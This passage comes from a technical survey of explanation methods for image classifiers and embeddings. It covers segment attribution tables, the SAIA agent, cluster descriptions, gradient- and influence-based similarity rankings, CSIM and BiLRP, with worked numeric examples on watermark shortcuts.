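| Multiplying the two images' concept strengths | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Blurring each concept in the picture | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Gradients | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The importances therefore preserve most of the information about how similar two images are, although for Euclidean distance the lead over the second method is small. For the dot product, a high score is partly expected, because the theorem implies that a regression that weights every importance by one half would be exact if the reconstruction were perfect. Like the theorem, the test shows that little is missing from the explanation as a whole, but it cannot confirm that any single concept has the right importance.

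The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 500 concepts, $R^2$ was 0.96 for cosine similarity and 0.97 for Euclidean distance. With 2,000 concepts, it fell to −14.81 and −230.06, far worse than always predicting the average similarity. The regression was fitted to only 2,400 pairs, so with 2,000 importances it could probably fit chance patterns that did not hold for new pairs.

### From clothes to class decisions

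Roberts and colleagues illustrate group explanations with the VITON-HD photographs, using DINOv3 and 1,500 concepts. They selected the 250 images with the strongest "stripes" concept and plotted their embeddings with UMAP, which showed several clusters. For each cluster, they computed the importances for all pairs and found the dominant concept, such as printed T-shirts in one cluster and garments with straps in another. Short-sleeved and long-sleeved striped shirts lay on opposite sides of the plot.

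They also grouped images by explanation instead of by embedding. Starting from a striped long-sleeved shirt, they computed a list of importances for its pairing with every other image and plotted the lists. Images similar to the shirt for the same reasons formed clusters. In one cluster, the main reasons were the neckline, the stripes and the contrast between garment and background. The lists can also be used to search for other pairs of images that are alike for the same reasons.

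These explanations all concern similarity in an embedding, not a class decision. The contrast between a garment and its background can make two photographs similar in the embedding even if a classifier built on the embedding would ignore that contrast. If the classifier is a single linear layer with weights $\mathbf{w}$ for a class, concept $k$ contributes $u_k\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{v}_k$ to the class score. One could group images by these contributions, much as PCX groups them by relevances, but Roberts and colleagues do not test this.

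The researchers list several limits of their method. It assumes that an embedding is a sum of concept directions, which recent research has questioned, so it may miss abstract properties or relations between objects. Sparse autoencoders can be unstable, so another training run may produce a different dictionary. The researchers try to reduce this problem by using activations from the second-to-last layer. The right number of concepts is also hard to determine. Background concepts often rank high in networks that have not been adapted to a particular subject, such as fashion. Nobody can yet see, as an image, what an embedding would look like with a concept removed.

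The researchers did not run a user study either, so it is unknown whether people would understand these explanations of similarity. The autoencoder provides only a numbered direction for each concept. The researchers named concept 1184 "stripes" after looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly.

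## Putting a group's shared reason into words

Most of the methods described so far need a person to look at a group of images and name what they have in common. Several newer methods generate the description automatically. This is difficult because images in a group usually share several properties, and the network may use only one of them.

Images in a group can share content that isn't the reason for their label. Suppose a clustering method finds forty photographs that a network labels "horse". Each shows a horse on a beach and carries the same photographer's watermark, and the label depends only on the watermark. "Horses on a beach" describes the group accurately but is the wrong explanation for the label. Erasing the watermark would change the label, but replacing the beach with a meadow would not.

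### Adding names to heat maps

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, get their evidence about the network from heat maps. A second program divides each image into named segments, such as "mane" or "watermark", and a Segment Attribution Table (SAT) lists how much heat falls on each. If $A$ is the heat map and the mask $M_i$ is 1 inside segment $i$ and 0 elsewhere, the segment's entry is its average heat per pixel:

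$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{\sum_{x,y}(M_i)_{x,y}\,A_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y}(M_i)_{x,y}}.$$

A segment's score is its average heat per pixel, so a 50-pixel watermark with a total heat of 4 scores 0.08, while a 400-pixel mane with a total heat of 8 scores 0.02. Averaging favours small segments with concentrated heat, which helps to expose watermarks but can understate a large background. If the heat map contains negative values, the method takes the absolute value of each average. Evidence for and against the class then cancels out within a segment, and a segment that counts strongly against the class can rank as high as one that counts strongly for it.

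Hinns and Martens explain a group by averaging the tables of its images in one of two ways. Relative aggregation averages a segment's score over only the images that contain the segment. Absolute aggregation averages over all the images, scoring the segment zero wherever it is missing. The table shows both for four images, only one of which has a watermark.

| Segment | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Relative | Absolute |
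|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.08 | – | – | – | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Mane | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The watermark ranks first under relative aggregation and ties with the mane under absolute aggregation. Relative aggregation is better for finding rare shortcuts, but a high relative score may come from a single noisy heat map, so it helps to know how many images contain the segment.

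SATs match segments by name, so a watermark has one row even if it appears in different corners. SpRAy would probably split the same images into several clusters.

### A watermark in every corner

Hinns and Martens tested this on photographs of horses and zebras. They put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra images and trained a series of networks, each on images with a different share of watermarked zebras. They compared each network's accuracy on clean test images with its accuracy on the same images with watermarks, and made SATs from the watermarked versions.

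The watermark stood out in the SATs once about 15% of the zebra training images had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until that share passed 25%, after which the difference in accuracy between the two test sets grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At the extreme, the network labelled every watermarked image "zebra" and every clean one "horse".

Hinns and Martens conclude that SATs can reveal a shortcut before it affects accuracy. This is plausible, because a watermark can raise the "zebra" score without changing the label. But they compared accuracies, not class scores, so the evidence that networks trained with 15% to 25% watermarks used the shortcut comes mostly from the heat maps. Every image used to build the SATs also had a watermark, so the test shows that the method can detect weak reliance on a shortcut, but not that it can find a shortcut present in only a few of the images.

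The names are another limitation, because a segment that nobody named would have had no row. The researchers gave the segmentation program twelve names for each class. ChatGPT had suggested these names, and the researchers edited them. For the watermark test, they replaced the least important name, "neck", with "watermark". The program can also choose segments without names, but then the result depends on what it detects.

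SAT scores have no fixed scale, so they are easiest to interpret by comparing segments or networks. Hinns and Martens compared two networks trained to recognise actions such as climbing and diving. The first was trained on photographs of each action in a typical setting, such as a rock wall for climbing. The second was also trained on photographs of the actions in other settings. For the three actions they report, the "person" segment scored higher in the second network, and segments such as rock and water generally scored lower, but "person" scored highest in only one of the six tables. The second network still relied on backgrounds, as expected, because most of its training images had the typical settings.

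### An agent that tests its own descriptions

A different approach is to guess the reason and then experiment on the network. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a program that does this in a loop using a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA can find the images in a collection that score highest for a class, generate new images from text, edit existing images and score the results with the network.

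1. Propose: SAIA looks at the highest-scoring images and suggests attributes the network may rely on.
2. Experiment: it generates or edits images to vary these attributes, compares the scores and settles on a description.
3. Evaluate: a separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the description is right, and ten for images that should score low. All twenty show the object, but only the first ten have the named attribute. An image generator produces the pictures and the network scores them.
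4. Revise: if the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again.

In one example, Li and colleagues asked what a suit detector relied on. SAIA's first answer was corporate settings, but some images with such settings scored low and some without them scored high. It then tested the wearer's gender. The images of men in suits shown in the example scored 0.65 to 0.75, while the images predicted to score low scored 0.17 to 0.27, so SAIA kept this answer. Most runs ended after two to four of the ten rounds allowed.

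To test SAIA against known answers, the researchers built 130 artificial recognition models with 18 types of reliance, such as on an object's colour, its setting or the gender of the person using it. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for the attribute. If $O(x)$ is the detector's score for image $x$, the model outputs

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the object and the attribute are present,}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if only the object is present,}\end{cases}$$

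and a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the object is absent. The strength of the reliance is $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a bird detector that relies on beaches would give a bird 0.80 on a beach but only 0.08 in a forest.

The main measure of success was predictiveness. For each description, the researchers generated ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, and counted how many scored as predicted. If nine of the first ten and eight of the second ten did, the predictiveness would be 17/20, or 0.85. SAIA's average predictiveness rose over successive rounds and approached that of the correct descriptions. It was also higher than that of three methods that did not revise their descriptions, including one that ran ten agents and kept the most predictive answer.

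This measure favors SAIA, which revises its descriptions until they pass a very similar test. Li and colleagues also asked another language model, GPT-4, which of two descriptions was closer in meaning to the correct one. SAIA's lead was modest on this more independent test. With $\alpha = 0.9$, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over those of the three other methods in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

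SAIA had more difficulty with models that relied on two attributes. The researchers built five models that required both attributes, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and five that required either one. SAIA found both attributes in four of the first five models but in only one of the second five. Its description for the detector of benches that were wooden or on a beach was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

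The second kind of model is like the network that labels some horse images by the animal and others by a watermark. Grouping the images first should help, because the images in each group would ideally share a single reason. Li and colleagues did not try grouping first, and SAIA starts from the highest-scoring images, which may all come from one group.

They also applied SAIA to two widely used networks, CLIP (which measures how well an image matches a text) and YOLOv8 (which detects objects). SAIA's descriptions included attributes of the surroundings and the camera angle. They checked these descriptions on real photographs with and without the named attribute.

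| Network and object | Attribute | Generated images: with / without | Real images: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Rear or 45-degree view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, but their sizes vary between generated and real images. For wine glasses, a fifth case, the difference shrank from 0.06 on generated images to 0.01 on real ones. Real photographs with and without a crosswalk can also differ in other ways, such as how large the pedestrian appears, so the table does not isolate the effect of the crosswalk.

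SAIA depends on an image generator that has biases. When asked for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man, so a test of ties in general could become a test of ties on men. Li and colleagues simulated such biases for a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man. SAIA found the right attribute every time, though it took longer when the generator was biased towards men. It did worse when the detector's reliance went against a stereotype, as with an apron detector that relied on the wearer being a man, perhaps because the language model was less likely to suggest that attribute. The artificial models also rely on attributes that the researchers had already put into words, while a real network may use a texture or a combination of patterns that has no short name.

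### Descriptions of content alone

Other methods describe a group without examining the network that produced it. Downey and Ravi (2025), in *Disjunctive and Conjunctive Normal Form Explanations of Clusters Using Auxiliary Information*, assume that every item already has a set of tags, which for an image could be the objects it shows. They look for the shortest list of tags such that every item in the cluster has at least one of them. If $T_i$ is the set of tags for item $i$, and $x_t$ is 1 when tag $t$ is on the list and 0 otherwise, the task is

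$$\min \sum_t x_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t\in T_i} x_t \ge 1 \ \text{ for every item } i.$$

This is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. Downey and Ravi solve it exactly with an integer programming solver, or approximately by repeatedly choosing the tag that covers the most remaining items. A longer description joins two such lists with "and". To find the second list, the method removes the tags on the first and solves the problem again.

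For example, suppose three photographs have the tags {sand, dog, rider}, {cliff, boat, rider} and {cliff, boat, umbrella}. No single tag appears in all three, but each photograph has "sand" or "cliff". With those two tags removed, each still has "rider" or "boat". The full description is "(sand or cliff) and (rider or boat)".

These formulas cannot distinguish shared content from a shared reason. If all forty horse photographs have the tags "horse", "beach" and "watermark", each tag alone is a shortest description, and the choice among them is arbitrary. Downey and Ravi, whose four datasets were all tables rather than images, encountered this problem in a cluster of college majors, where at least eight tags applied to every item and their two algorithms chose different tags. For another cluster, the shortest description was that graduates' extra earnings were either below or above the median,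 which would be true of almost any cluster. They fixed this by allowing only the more common tag from each pair of opposites.

*ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati et al., 2026) describes a set of images in ordinary prose. It shows a language model ten random images from the set and asks questions about them, such as what colour the desert is. If the answer is "gold", it uses a dictionary of word relations to form the more general claims "yellow" and "chromatic colour". It then checks the claims on the whole set with CLIP, starting with the most general, and keeps the most specific one that holds for at least 80% of the images. The accepted claims become the starting points for further questions, and finally the language model turns them into a paragraph.

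The researchers tested short versions of these descriptions on 105 groups of artworks, each with the same artist, genre and style. They ranked their method against several vision-language models on seven measures of caption quality. It had the best average rank, 7.57, just ahead of the next method at 8.36. On groups of photographs, its lead was larger (2.50 against 4.31). In a study of longer descriptions of photographs, 198 people rated the descriptions' accuracy at 3.76 out of 5 on average.

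All these tests compare the text with the pictures. CLIP checks whether a claim fits an image, but none of the tests involves a classifier's decision. The 80% rule could also reject a claim that describes a shortcut. Most of the horse photographs in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study had no photographer's tag, so a claim about the tag would fail the rule for the horse class as a whole. The method is more likely to report the tag for a cluster in which nearly every image has it, but only if one of its questions leads to a claim about the tag.

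### From a description to a claim about the network

A description of content can still suggest possible reasons. To test whether the network relies on one of them, researchers can edit the named attribute in the group's images and measure how the class score changes. But the edit itself can also affect the score. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), which tests 40 classifiers on objects with changed backgrounds, notes that pasting an object into a picture can change a classifier's answer even when the background is not the cause. The paper therefore compares 800 original images with 800 that differ only by the paste, and excludes any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight.

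The same precaution works for the horses on the beach. With invented scores, the experiment might look like this.

| Attribute | Edit | Control edit | "Horse" score after edit | "Horse" score after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Erase the watermark | Fill in an equal area elsewhere | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| Beach | Paste the horse onto a meadow | Paste it onto another beach | 8.5 | 8.6 |

Erasing the watermark lowers the score by 5.7 more than its control does, while erasing the beach lowers it by 0.1 more. The watermark is therefore a reason for the label, and the beach is at most a very minor one.

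A network may use an attribute even when erasing it has little effect. If either the watermark or the horse's head were enough for a high score, erasing one would change little because the other would remain. To see the effect, one would have to erase both or add the watermark to pictures without horses. The effect can also vary within the group. An average fall of 3 could mean that every image's score fell by 3, or that half the scores fell by 6 and the rest stayed the same. In the second case, the watermark explains only half of the images, and the group should be split.

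## Ranking images by how alike the network treats them

A ranking orders the reference images by how similarly the network treats them to a chosen image, the query, with the most similar first, whereas a group only includes or excludes each image. If the query is a horse photograph that the network recognises by its watermark, other watermarked pictures should rank above horse photographs that it recognises by the animal itself.

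The order depends on a relevance metric, a function that scores how alike two images are to the model. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, compare many such functions. The usual default is the distance between feature vectors:

$$R(x,x') = -\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ can be the activations of the last hidden layer or of all hidden layers together. The minus sign gives closer images a higher score.

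This distance counts every difference between two feature vectors, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. The earlier example had an embedding with one number for legs and one for grass, and only legs affected the "horse" score. In that embedding, a horse at (3, 0) is 9 away from one at (3, 9), though both get the same score, and only 1 away from one at (4, 0). Lam and colleagues object to explanation by similar examples on these grounds, because the network may not have classified the examples by the same decision logic.

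### Distance across the chosen boundaries

Lam and colleagues rank the images inside a decision region with the boundaries that define it. Each boundary $\mathbf{h}$ has a normal vector $W_{\mathbf{h}}$, which is perpendicular to the surface. The method takes the inner product of each feature map with each normal and adds up the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(x,x') = \sum_{\mathbf{h}\in P(x)}\big|\langle W_{\mathbf{h}},\psi(x)\rangle - \langle W_{\mathbf{h}},\psi(x')\rangle\big|.$$

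They describe this as projecting the feature maps onto the normals. A strict projection would also divide by the length of each normal, and the formula's omission of this step can change the order of the images. Suppose there are two boundaries, with normals (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The query's feature map is (0, 0), and those of two other images are (1, 0) and (0, 5).

| Measure | Distance to (1, 0) | Distance to (0, 5) | Ranked first |
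|---|---|---|---|
| Formula as published | 1 | 0.5 | (0, 5) |
| Normals scaled to length 1 | 1 | 5 | (1, 0) |
| Euclidean distance | 1 | 5 | (1, 0) |

A good argument for the published version is that each term measures how much the gap between the top two class scores would differ between the two images if the network were linear, because the normal is the gradient of that gap. Differences that hardly affect the gap therefore count for little. The published distances also don't depend on the scale of the features. If the second number in every feature map is made ten times smaller and the weights that use it ten times larger, no prediction changes. The normals are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the images are at (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The published distances are still 1 and 0.5. The distances with unit normals also become 1 and 0.5, which reverses their order even though the network computes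 the same function.

However, a boundary with a steep gradient can outweigh all the others. Some sampled boundaries are also not real, and their gradients provide little information about the network's scores near the query.

Differences in a direction that no chosen boundary uses do not affect the distance. If the feature maps had a third number for grass, and both normals were zero in that coordinate, an image at (0, 0, 100) would be at distance zero from the query. This is an advantage over plain feature distance when the network ignores grass.

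But the algorithm chooses boundaries to exclude images with other labels, not to distinguish one dog from another, and it stops once those images are excluded. The chosen set may therefore omit directions that affect the class scores. If a single boundary was enough to exclude the cats, the whole ranking depends on one number per image. Suppose the only boundary has the normal (1, 1), where the first feature records a horse's head and the second a watermark. Images at (3, 0) and (0, 3) are then at distance zero from each other, although the network relies on the head in one and the watermark in the other.

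The published evidence for the ranking is a case study on photographs of faces, which the network classified as "male" or "female". For a picture of a woman, the four top-ranked images were all of adult women, while the four nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance included a baby. The two searches used different distances and different candidates, because only the ranking was restricted to the decision region, so the example cannot show which difference excluded the baby. The network may also have treated the baby the same way as the women, even though a baby looks out of place to a person.

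### The effect of a training step

The gradient measure of Charpiat and colleagues is based on how a further training step on one image would affect the network's outputs for others. A step that changes the network's parameters $\theta$ to move the output for one image most affects the outputs for images that the network can hardly tell apart from that image.

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be a single output, such as one class score. To raise it by a small amount $\varepsilon$, one can change the parameters by

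$$\delta\theta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\rVert^2}.$$

The output for another image $x'$ then changes by approximately $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\cdot\delta\theta$, which equals $\varepsilon$ times

$$k(x,x') = \frac{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')}{\lVert\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\rVert^2}.$$

If the gradients are (2, 0) for $x$ and (1, 1) for $x'$, then $k(x,x')$ is 2/4 = 0.5, so a step that raises the output for $x$ by 0.1 raises the output for $x'$ by 0.05. In the other direction, $k(x',x)$ is 2/2 = 1. Dividing the dot product by both gradients' lengths instead gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.71 in both directions.

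The gradient for a weight is the activation that enters it multiplied by the effect on the output of the neuron it feeds. In a network whose weights each have one use, the dot product of two gradients is therefore

$$\sum_i \lambda_i(x,x')\,a_i(x)\,a_i(x'),$$

where $a_i$ are the activations and $\lambda_i$ is large when the neurons that use $a_i$ affect the output in the same way for both images. A comparison of feature vectors would give all activations in a layer the same weight, and someone would have to choose the layer. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) names the freedom from this choice as an advantage of gradients, although it looks for a smaller representation that needs no gradients at all.

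A convolutional layer applies the same filter weights at every position, so the gradient for a weight adds up contributions from the whole image. Two watermarks in different corners can therefore produce similar gradients, whereas a cell-by-cell comparison of heat maps would show them as different.

Charpiat and colleagues prove that two images with the same gradient also have the same output, as long as the network's last layer is linear or linear followed by a standard activation. For networks without shared weights, they also prove that every activation that affects the output is the same for both images. Equal gradients are therefore a much stricter condition than equal outputs.

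Gradients can still depend on features that the network does not use. In the example with legs and grass, the gradient of the "horse" score with respect to the last layer's weights is the embedding, so the gradients for the horses at (3, 0) and (3, 9) have a cosine of only 0.32. Grass affects the gradient even though its weight is now zero, because a training step could change that weight. In earlier layers, weights that affect only the grass number have a gradient of zero, so taking gradients through the whole network reduces the problem but does not remove it. A boundary between "horse" and another class would put these two horses at distance zero if its normal had no grass component.

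Summing the cosine similarities between an image's gradient and the gradients of all images in a collection estimates how many of them the network treats like that image. This sum is a graded counterpart to representativeness. Computing it for every image takes only two passes over the collection, because one can add up the normalised gradients once and reuse the total. If an image has very few neighbours, the network may have memorised its label.

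Charpiat and colleagues tried their measure on a network that aligns building maps with satellite pictures. For one residential area, the nearest neighbours by gradient showed similar areas, while the researchers could make no sense of the neighbours chosen by feature distance in a standard network. For some other pictures, such as those with large buildings, they could not see why the network treated the neighbours as similar.

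### Feature similarity times error similarity

Many implementations use the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, in place of the gradient of an output. Hanawa and colleagues worked out the result for a linear layer followed by a softmax, which is how most classifiers end. Let $h$ be the feature vector that enters the layer, $p$ the vector of class probabilities and $e_y$ a vector with a 1 for the label $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The error is $r = p - e_y$. For the usual cross-entropy loss $\ell$, the gradient with respect to the weights $w_c$ of class $c$ is

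$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_c} = r_c\,h.$$

The dot product of two images' gradients sums over the classes, and the features come out as a common factor:

$$\sum_c r_c r'_c\,\langle h,h'\rangle = \langle r,r'\rangle\,\langle h,h'\rangle.$$

Dividing by the lengths gives $\cos(r,r')\cos(h,h')$. Two images are similar by this measure if they have similar features and the network makes similar errors on them.

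The choice between dot product and cosine matters a great deal. Suppose a network has two features and two classes, and the "horse" score minus the "car" score is twice the first feature minus twice the second. The query image shows a horse and has features (2, 1), and the network labels it "horse" with a probability of 0.88. Image B shows a car but is mislabeled "horse" in the data.

| Image | Features | Label in the data | Feature distance | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
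|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | Horse | 2.24 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| B | (1, 2) | Horse (wrong) | 1.41 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| C | (1.5, 2) | Car | 1.12 | −0.32 | −0.89 |

Feature distance ranks the car C first. The dot product ranks the mislabelled image B first because the network's error on it is so large. The cosine's top image is A, whose features are in exactly the same proportion as the query's. More generally, Hanawa and colleagues explain that the dot product can fail because an image with an extremely long gradient can outrank a better match, even if its cosine with the query is only slightly above zero. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the dot product repeatedly ranked a few such images highly for many queries, regardless of class. Based on their tests, they recommend the cosine, which ignores length.

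For unlabelled reference images, one can compute the loss using the network's own prediction as the label, which rules out errors as large as the one on B. But the gradient is still longest for images the network is unsure about, so the dot product would favour them. Charpiat and colleagues avoid the loss, partly because its gradient depends on the training objective and, when labels are noisy, on noise that the network could not fit.

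The error factor also makes it easy to mistake a shared label for shared reasoning. $\cos(r,r')$ is between 0.5 and 1 for two images with the same label, and at most 0.5, often negative, for two with different labels. With only two classes it is exactly 1 or −1, so at the last layer, images within a class are ranked by feature cosine alone. Seldon's *Similarity explanations for ImageNet*, a tutorial for the Alibi library, applies the gradient cosine to a ResNet50 network and 1,000 images from ten classes. For five sample queries, it compares the average similarity to each class and reports that the query's own class scored highest, as expected. Much of this result could come from the labels in the formula, and the result does not show whether the top images within the class share the query's reasons.

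### Influence and attribution to training images

Influence functions come from a different question: how much would the loss on the query rise if one left a particular image out of the training set and trained again? Retraining for every image is impractical, so the usual approximation is

$$R_{\mathrm{IF}}(x,x') = \langle \nabla_\theta\ell(x),\,H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(x')\rangle,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse gives more weight to parameters that the training data determine only loosely. If the loss curves a hundred times less along one parameter than along another, and the two do not interact, a match in the first counts a hundred times more.

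Influence is therefore a poor measure of how alike the network treats two images. If the training set contains a hundred nearly identical pictures of a horse, leaving one out changes almost nothing, so each has little influence on the others even though the network treats them alike. Influence functions are also dot products, so they too favor images with long gradients. A variant called relative influence uses the cosine instead. All versions need the inverse Hessian, which takes a lot of computation to approximate for a large network.

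Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, describe a cheaper way to trace a prediction to training images, now called DualXDA. They keep the network's features $\mathbf{f}$ but replace its last layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. They justify this choice by theoretical and experimental work in which ordinary training also tends to widen the margin. The new classifier's score for class $c$ is a sum of contributions from the training images, and image $i$ contributes

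$$A_{i,c}(x) = \beta_{i,c}\,\langle \mathbf{f}(x_i),\mathbf{f}(x)\rangle.$$

The coefficient $\beta_{i,c}$ is positive or zero if image $i$ belongs to class $c$ and negative or zero otherwise. It is zero for every image well beyond the margin, so the explanation includes only a few images. A setting that softens the margin controls how many images it includes, and Yolcu and colleagues warn that too few may not cover all aspects of the model's behaviour.

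This sparsity is a disadvantage for ranking by shared reasoning. A typical horse image far from the margin has a coefficient of zero, so it contributes nothing even if its features are identical to the query's. The top-ranked images are the ones that determine the boundary. The ranking shows which training images support the label when the last layer is replaced.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) uses such a list to study a network that recognises individual gorillas, and its results illustrate the gap between contribution and influence. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict a gorilla's sex from the network's activations and traced the predictions back to training images. Heat maps for a correctly classified female and for the images that supported the prediction highlighted faces and bodies, but also nursing infants, which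 the researchers consider a potential shortcut. Maturing males, which are hard to tell from females by eye, made up a disproportionate share of the images behind the classifier. Yet when the researchers left out all the pictures of any one gorilla and refitted the classifier, its performance on new gorillas hardly changed.

### Pairs that are alike for the same reason

All the metrics so far give one number for each pair of images. A striped shirt may score equally high with another striped shirt and with a plain shirt that has the same neckline. Roberts and colleagues propose Exemplar Retrieval, a search that distinguishes these cases. The user supplies a pair of images, and the search returns other pairs that are similar for the same reason.

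The method gives each pair an explanation vector, which lists the importance of each concept, measured by how much removing that concept from the embeddings lowers the pair's similarity. It computes this vector for the given pair and for every candidate pair, then ranks the candidates by the dot product of their vectors with the given pair's vector.

The dot product again favors longer vectors. Suppose the importances of stripes and neckline are (4, 1) for the given pair, (3, 1) for one candidate and (2, 8) for another. The dot products are 13 and 16, so the second candidate ranks first, although its two garments are alike mainly in their necklines. The cosines are 0.997 and 0.47, so the first candidate would rank first by cosine. The number of candidates is also a problem, since 1,000 images form almost half a million pairs. Fixing one image of the pair reduces the search to 999 candidates,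 but then every result must be similar to that image.

The evidence is four example pairs of clothing photographs. Roberts and colleagues compared their method with a search for pairs whose cosine similarity was closest to that of the given pair. Their method found striped shirts where the other search returned plain ones, and it also preserved dark colours, necklines and sleeve styles. The other search is easy to beat, because two pairs can have the same similarity score without having anything else in common. A harder test would compare the method with a search for images close to both members of the pair.

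### Comparing the concepts themselves

A related measure, CSIM, compares two images directly by their concepts. Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues (2026), in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, use a sparse autoencoder to turn each embedding into a list $u$ of concept strengths. The similarity of two images is the cosine of their lists:

$$\mathrm{CSIM}(x_1,x_2) = \frac{\langle u_1,u_2\rangle}{\lVert u_1\rVert\,\lVert u_2\rVert}.$$

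CSIM can differ from similarity in the embedding because it treats all concepts as unrelated. In the earlier example of a truck and a car with overlapping concept directions, the dot product of the embeddings was 0.6, but the concept strengths are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the CSIM is zero.

To test CSIM, the researchers altered photographs of clothing and compared each with its original, using the network DINOv3 and 1,000 concepts.

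| Change to the photograph | CSIM with the original |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 0.995 |
| Small shift | 0.953 |
| Padding | 0.917 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 0.997 |
| Inverted colours | 0.956 |
| Heavy blur | 0.819 |
| Replacement by plain white | 0.069 |
| Random noise | 0.051 |

Roberts and colleagues wanted high scores for changes that preserve a garment's meaning and low scores for changes that destroy it. They count CSIM's scores for greyscale and colour-inverted images as failures and attribute them to the network's embeddings. But CSIM may be right in these cases as a measure of how the network treats images. If the embedding hardly registers colour, an accurate measure should give the original and altered images a high similarity score.

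Users can also weight each concept before computing the cosine. The researchers tested this on a second set of clothing photographs, with 59 concepts they selected by hand. Setting the weights of the relevant concepts to zero raised the average similarity of striped and plain garments from 0.53 to 0.72, while keeping only those concepts lowered it to 0.40. For V-necks and crew necks, removing the relevant concepts raised the similarity only from 0.63 to 0.64, probably because patterns and other features dominated the comparison.

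Such weights reflect what the user cares about, so the resulting ranking no longer describes the network alone. Even without weights, CSIM measures which concepts are present, not which ones a classifier uses. The researchers leave a comparison with human judgements to future work.

### Explaining why two images match

A ranking may itself need explaining. An ordinary heat map is not enough, because a similarity score is computed from two images, and the important parts of one can depend on the image it is compared with.

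Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, explain a score with a heat map and a named attribute. Their method, SANE, covers parts of the query and measures how far its similarity to the other image falls. A separate network predicts which attributes the query has and where. SANE then chooses the attribute $i$ with the highest value of

$$\phi_1\hat{a}_i + \phi_2\cos(\mathbf{m},\mathbf{n}_i) + \phi_3 T_i,$$

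where $\hat{a}_i$ is the predicted strength of the attribute, $\mathbf{m}$ is the heat map for the match and $\mathbf{n}_i$ is a map of where the attribute appears. $T_i$ measures how useful the attribute is for explaining this similarity model in general, and the constants $\phi_1$ to $\phi_3$ are tuned on separate data. The attribute adds information where location alone says little. If a ring matches a necklace, a map that highlights the whole necklace is uninformative, but "golden" is not.

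Covering parts of both images and averaging the results can hide the importance of a feature they share. Suppose two garments match because each has a special button. Covering one button lowers the similarity, but covering both may leave it high, since neither garment then shows a button. Covering parts of only the query image avoids this problem, but the explanation then depends on which image is the query. For example, a necklace may match a ring because it is golden, while the ring matches the necklace because it contains black. SANE works with any similarity model, but its standard version needs training images labelled with attributes, of which one fashion dataset has 205.

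BiLRP, from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), needs no attribute labels and assigns the score to pairs of regions, one from each image. It extends LRP, the method that passes a class score back to the pixels, to the dot product of two embeddings. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')),$$

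where $\Phi_k$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first map by every entry of the second. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) compares it with integrated Jacobians, a method that also multiplies two such matrices but obtains them by averaging gradients over a series of intermediate inputs.

For example, two horse photographs might each consist of an animal region and a watermark region, and have the embeddings (2, 4) and (1, 3). LRP splits each number between the two regions, and the animal's share is listed first.

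| Number in the embedding | Query: animal, watermark | Match: animal, watermark |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Second | 1, 3 | 0, 3 |

The first number contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the link between the two animals. The second contributes 1 × 3 = 3 to the link from the query's animal to the other photograph's watermark, and 3 × 3 = 9 to the link between the watermarks. These add up to 14, the dot product of the embeddings, so the photographs match mainly because of their watermarks. Two separate heat maps could show that both watermarks matter, but not that they match each other. Two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so a readable drawing has to combine pixels into regions and show only the strongest links.

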